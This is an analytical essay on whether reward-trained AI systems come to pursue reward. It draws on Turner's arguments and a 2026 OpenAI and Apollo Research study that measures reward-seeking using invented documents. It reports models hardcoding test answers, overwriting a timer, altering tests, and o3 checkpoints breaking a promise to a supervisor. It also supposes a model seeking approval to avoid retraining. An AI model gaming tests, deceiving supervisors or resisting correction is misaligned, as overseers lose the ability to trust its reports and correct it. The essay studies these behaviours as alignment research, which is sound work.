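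Another reader tried the method on an argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had described how an AI system trained by reward might eventually seize control to get more of it. This reader thought the argument would be just as good with "reward" replaced by "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner still disagreed, but now about a particular step in the argument. He thought that without the word "reward" it becomes harder to justify singling out this goal from all the others the system might have acquired.

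Plainer terms can also reintroduce the mental language they were meant to remove. Turner proposed replacing "optimal" with a phrase about actions with the highest expected utility relative to a system's "imputed beliefs". A reader objected that this leaves open what a belief is and how to impute one reliably.

### Which computations were strengthened

"Reinforcement" isn't quite neutral either. In the two-action program with a baseline of 1.5, a reward of 1 made the preceding choice less likely, so the reward signal is not always a reinforcer in the psychologists' sense. Turner originally wrote in his essay that reward reinforces the computations that come before it, but in November 2022 he added a note that this is "not true in general".

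Describing an update as strengthening computations also requires identifying which ones it strengthened. Turner writes of strengthening routines for recognising and seeking out rubbish, but REINFORCE has no step that searches for the routine responsible for an action. It changes every parameter according to how that parameter affects the probability of the action just taken.

Suppose the robot's log-odds of picking up an object are the sum of three weights, and each weight counts only when its cue is present:

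- the object looks like rubbish;
- the wall is blue;
- something in the robot indicates that the trainer will reward it for picking the object up.

All three weights start at 0, so the robot picks up the object half the time. The step size is 0.4, the reward is 1 and the baseline is 0. If the robot picks up some rubbish in a blue room, the rule adds 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the weight of each cue that was present. The third weight also gains 0.2 if the robot already has a state that tracks the trainer, and otherwise stays at 0.

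We could describe this update as strengthening a response to rubbish, to blue walls or to what the trainer will reward. These descriptions imply different behaviour in other rooms and with other trainers. An experimenter can separate the first two by repainting the walls, as Meehl's Martian did. The third is harder to state in neutral terms, because the trainer has not pressed the button yet and may not press it. The cue is a state of the robot about a future event, and that state can be mistaken. So "reinforcement" may describe the update without implying that the robot wants anything, but we may still need mental terms to say what the update reinforced.

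### The argument Turner withdrew

In 2022 Turner argued that reward would become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, but that the system wouldn't know about reward at that point. In the example, the third weight would stay at 0 while the others grew. He has since withdrawn this argument for language models, because they learn about rewards, graders and tests from text before reward training starts. The third cue may therefore be present from the first update of that training.

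He now divides his position into three claims: that reward is not by definition what a trained system aims at, that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and that systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily optimise the reward signal. The first claim seems right, since the mathematics is about average reward and doesn't specify the system's aims. The second seems too strong, because a designer who wants a robot to collect cans and rewards it for each one has represented a goal, though that goal may not become the robot's. The third is a prediction that experiments could refute.

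Language models often cheat on programming tasks, for instance by writing in the answers a test expects instead of writing a working program. Some people asked Turner whether this refuted his claim. He replied that such models exploit a badly specified task, whereas he had written about systems that pursue the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function to always return the highest possible number. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards doing this, and Claude modified its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

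It is not always clear whether a model has tampered with its reward or exploited its task. One reader mentioned a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer to show zero seconds. The model tampered with its reward if the timer is part of the reward function, but exploited the task if the timer only supplies information to that function, as a camera might. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, preferred the second description but accepted that there are probably borderline cases.

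Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it by itself. He would consider this prediction wrong if, without anyone telling or showing it how to maximise reward, a system both chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal.

### Learners inside learners

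Turner restricts his argument to model-free methods like REINFORCE and accepts that some planning systems maximise reward explicitly. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those with the best estimated results. Its reward records wins and losses, so "it maximises expected reward" roughly describes a calculation the program carries out.

According to the writer Gwern, the argument still fails when restricted to model-free methods, because a simple update rule can produce a network that itself learns in a more sophisticated way. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network to choose between two slot machines, and the left one pays. If the machines then swap places, the network will keep choosing the left one until many further updates have changed its weights. Now suppose a second network also receives a record of its past rewards, and the machines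 occasionally swap during its training. After training ends and its weights are fixed, it might still respond to a swap by changing machines after five losses.

Gwern concludes that the second network optimises reward, even though nothing in REINFORCE represents reward as a goal. The network uses reward as information. But Gwern mentions that a one-line rule could do the same job, by staying with a machine while recent rewards are high enough and switching otherwise, and we would hesitate to say that this rule wants reward. By Bennett's unity condition, the case that the network wants reward would be stronger if it also found new ways to get it, such as using a third machine after reading a sign that it pays double.

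Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, was more concerned about imperfect graders. He argued that a system won't learn to pursue the finished task instead of reward unless finishing the task and getting reward match perfectly in practice. If the trainer rewards the right action in 90 of 100 situations and mistakenly rewards a wrong one in the other 10, a robot that always does the right thing gets 90 rewards, while one that does whatever the trainer will reward gets 100. Updates in those 10 situations strengthen the tendency to do what the trainer will reward and weaken the tendency to do the right thing.

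Byrnes thought that what a cleaning robot comes to want could depend on the order of events in its training. If finishing the task and getting the reward coincide in the first examples, the robot may come to want either or both. If it wants only clean floors by the time it encounters the trainer's mistakes in giving rewards, and it is clever enough to foresee that they would change its goal, it may avoid the situations where they occur. The argument depends on how a particular system learns, which is hard to determine without measurement.

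### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published a way to measure reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A grader can be the process that scores the model in training, a test, or a monitor that checks its work later. Their definition excludes a well-known program that was meant to win a boat race but circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points, because it got a high score without representing its grader.

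As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to please the developers. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader rewards something the developers don't want. They could have described what the grader rewards in the prompt, but a capable model may disbelieve the description, or recognise the test and do what it thinks the testers want. In its account of the work, OpenAI considers such tests bound to be unreliable.

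The researchers instead trained the model to predict the text of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, all written as if certain facts were true. The documents described what various authorities prefer but did not show AI systems acting on those preferences, because the model could then have imitated those systems.

At first the documents described only one authority at a time, which caused a problem. A model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional European regulation required a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply and adopted the style, so it followed the regulation only because of what it believed about the leadership.

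The final method sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model reads that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer the longer for-loops. Another copy reads the reverse. There are about 4,600 documents for each authority's preference. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculate

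gap = log-odds of comprehensions in the first copy − log-odds in the second.

A positive gap means that the copies favour the grader's preference over the users'. Suppose a belief about the grader shifts the log-odds by *g* toward what the grader prefers, and a belief about users shifts them by *u* toward what users prefer. The first copy's log-odds change by *g* − *u* and the second's by *u* − *g*, so the gap is 2(*g* − *u*). A gap of zero could mean that neither belief affects the log-odds or that both affect them equally.

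The researchers checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most comparisons, but on three of the four sets of tasks the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the researchers think their training had not fully removed this tendency.

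### A promise to a supervisor

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of training. This training run rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints favoured the grader more strongly over users, leadership and the fictional regulation. The gap between two authorities changed much less when neither was the grader. The shift towards the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others, including a set of ordinary programming exercises.

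In a further test, of honesty, the model has to finish a coding task with a tool that requires administrator rights. To get these rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy was given text in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other was given the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

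| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. So the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task had little effect, and the belief that it rewards honesty nearly stopped the lying. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint considerably more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

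The researchers also tested two models trained by Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Redwood had rewarded the models for passing programming tests, and they had learned to alter the tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to alter them.

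Later checkpoints might only be better at using what they have read. They mention the documents more often in their written reasoning. When the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap for the grader still grew, but this left very few answers from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of ten sets of tasks. A model that has become a better programmer might also treat anything to do with grading as more relevant. The researchers suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they had not yet done so.

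One reader of the shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* remarked that a company's leadership would be unlikely to have a strong policy on quotation marks, another of the styles in the experiment. That could have made the leadership's supposed wishes easier to ignore. The same reader expected safety training to strengthen the developers' side, but noted that gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader despite such training. One of the researchers told another reader that more capable models may recognise that the documents are invented. The growth in o3 comes from a single training run, so other runs might differ.

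### Why the definition says "believes"

The two copies of the late checkpoint had the same history of rewards, because they came from one model and, between reading the documents and facing the supervisor, neither was rewarded for keeping or breaking a promise. Someone who knew only which behaviour had earned rewards would have predicted the same rate for both. The outcome devaluation experiments with rats have the same structure, except that the experimenters changed how much the rats liked the outcome.

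A behaviourist could include what each copy read in its history, just as some behaviourists explain people's goals by the verbal rules they have learned. But both copies had read about the same two authorities and the same two kinds of conduct. The important difference was which authority was described as preferring which conduct. To predict which copy will break its promise, we have to say what its documents claimed about the grader and assume that this claim still has an effect inside the model.

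The claims were also invented. What OpenAI's real graders reward was the same for both copies, so it can't explain the difference between them. To explain it, we need a state of the model that we identify by what it is about and that can be false, so the definition has to include "believes" or an equivalent word. As with the expectancies of MacCorquodale and Meehl, we can define this state by its causes and effects. Invented documents produce it, the model can usually report it when asked, and it changes whether the model keeps a promise.

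### Wanting reward and using it

The experiment doesn't show why the grader's verdict affects the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means to something else, such as preventing changes to its own goals. Similarly, an employee who does whatever the boss praises may love praise or need the job, and in either case will act differently after learning that the boss's tastes have changed.

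To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to change what approval leads to. For instance, they could write in the documents that nobody uses the grader's scores and that the scores have no effect on the model. A model that sought approval to avoid retraining should then stop trying to please the grader, while one that wanted approval for its own sake should continue. This would be closer to making the pellet unpleasant for the rat.

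The model's written reasoning does not settle what the model is optimising for either. Turner points out that mentions of getting a higher reward may only refer to doing the task well, or may repeat how texts describe AI systems.

The promise test also doesn't show that o3 is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. In his definition, reward conflicts with finishing the task, but here the grader was supposed to reward finishing the task, and the conflict was with honesty. In an example closer to his definition, a user asked for an odd number, a note attached to the request showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint answered 4. The researchers present this as an illustration, but they also report that the early and late checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39% to 42% of cases in tests aimed at such behaviour. Turner requires 70%, as well as attempts to influence the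 reward signal itself.

### Predictions for a new situation

The different descriptions of a reward-trained model lead to different predictions when circumstances change. Suppose a model has often earned rewards by breaking promises in order to finish its tasks. The table compares the predictions for when the model learns that the grader now rewards honesty, and for when it believes that nobody is grading it.

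| Description of the model | The grader now rewards honesty | Nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards have strengthened promise-breaking | Goes on breaking promises until new rewards change it | Breaks promises in similar situations |
| It wants to finish the task | Goes on breaking promises if that helps | Breaks promises if that helps |
| It seeks the grader's approval | Stops at once | No definite prediction |
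| Training tends to increase its average reward | No prediction until training resumes | No prediction |

The late o3 checkpoint roughly matched the prediction in the third row when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. That row is much less useful when nobody is grading, because there is no approval to seek. If the model wanted approval only as a means to something else, we would have to know what that was. Its reward history at least suggests where to start, but someone still has to decide which situations count as similar for the model.

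None of the rows fits the early checkpoint well. Its promise-breaking differed by 16 points between the two beliefs, which is too much for a model unaffected by the grader and too little for one that responds only to the grader. To predict what it will do next, we would need to know how much weight it gives the grader compared with its other reasons for keeping or breaking a promise.
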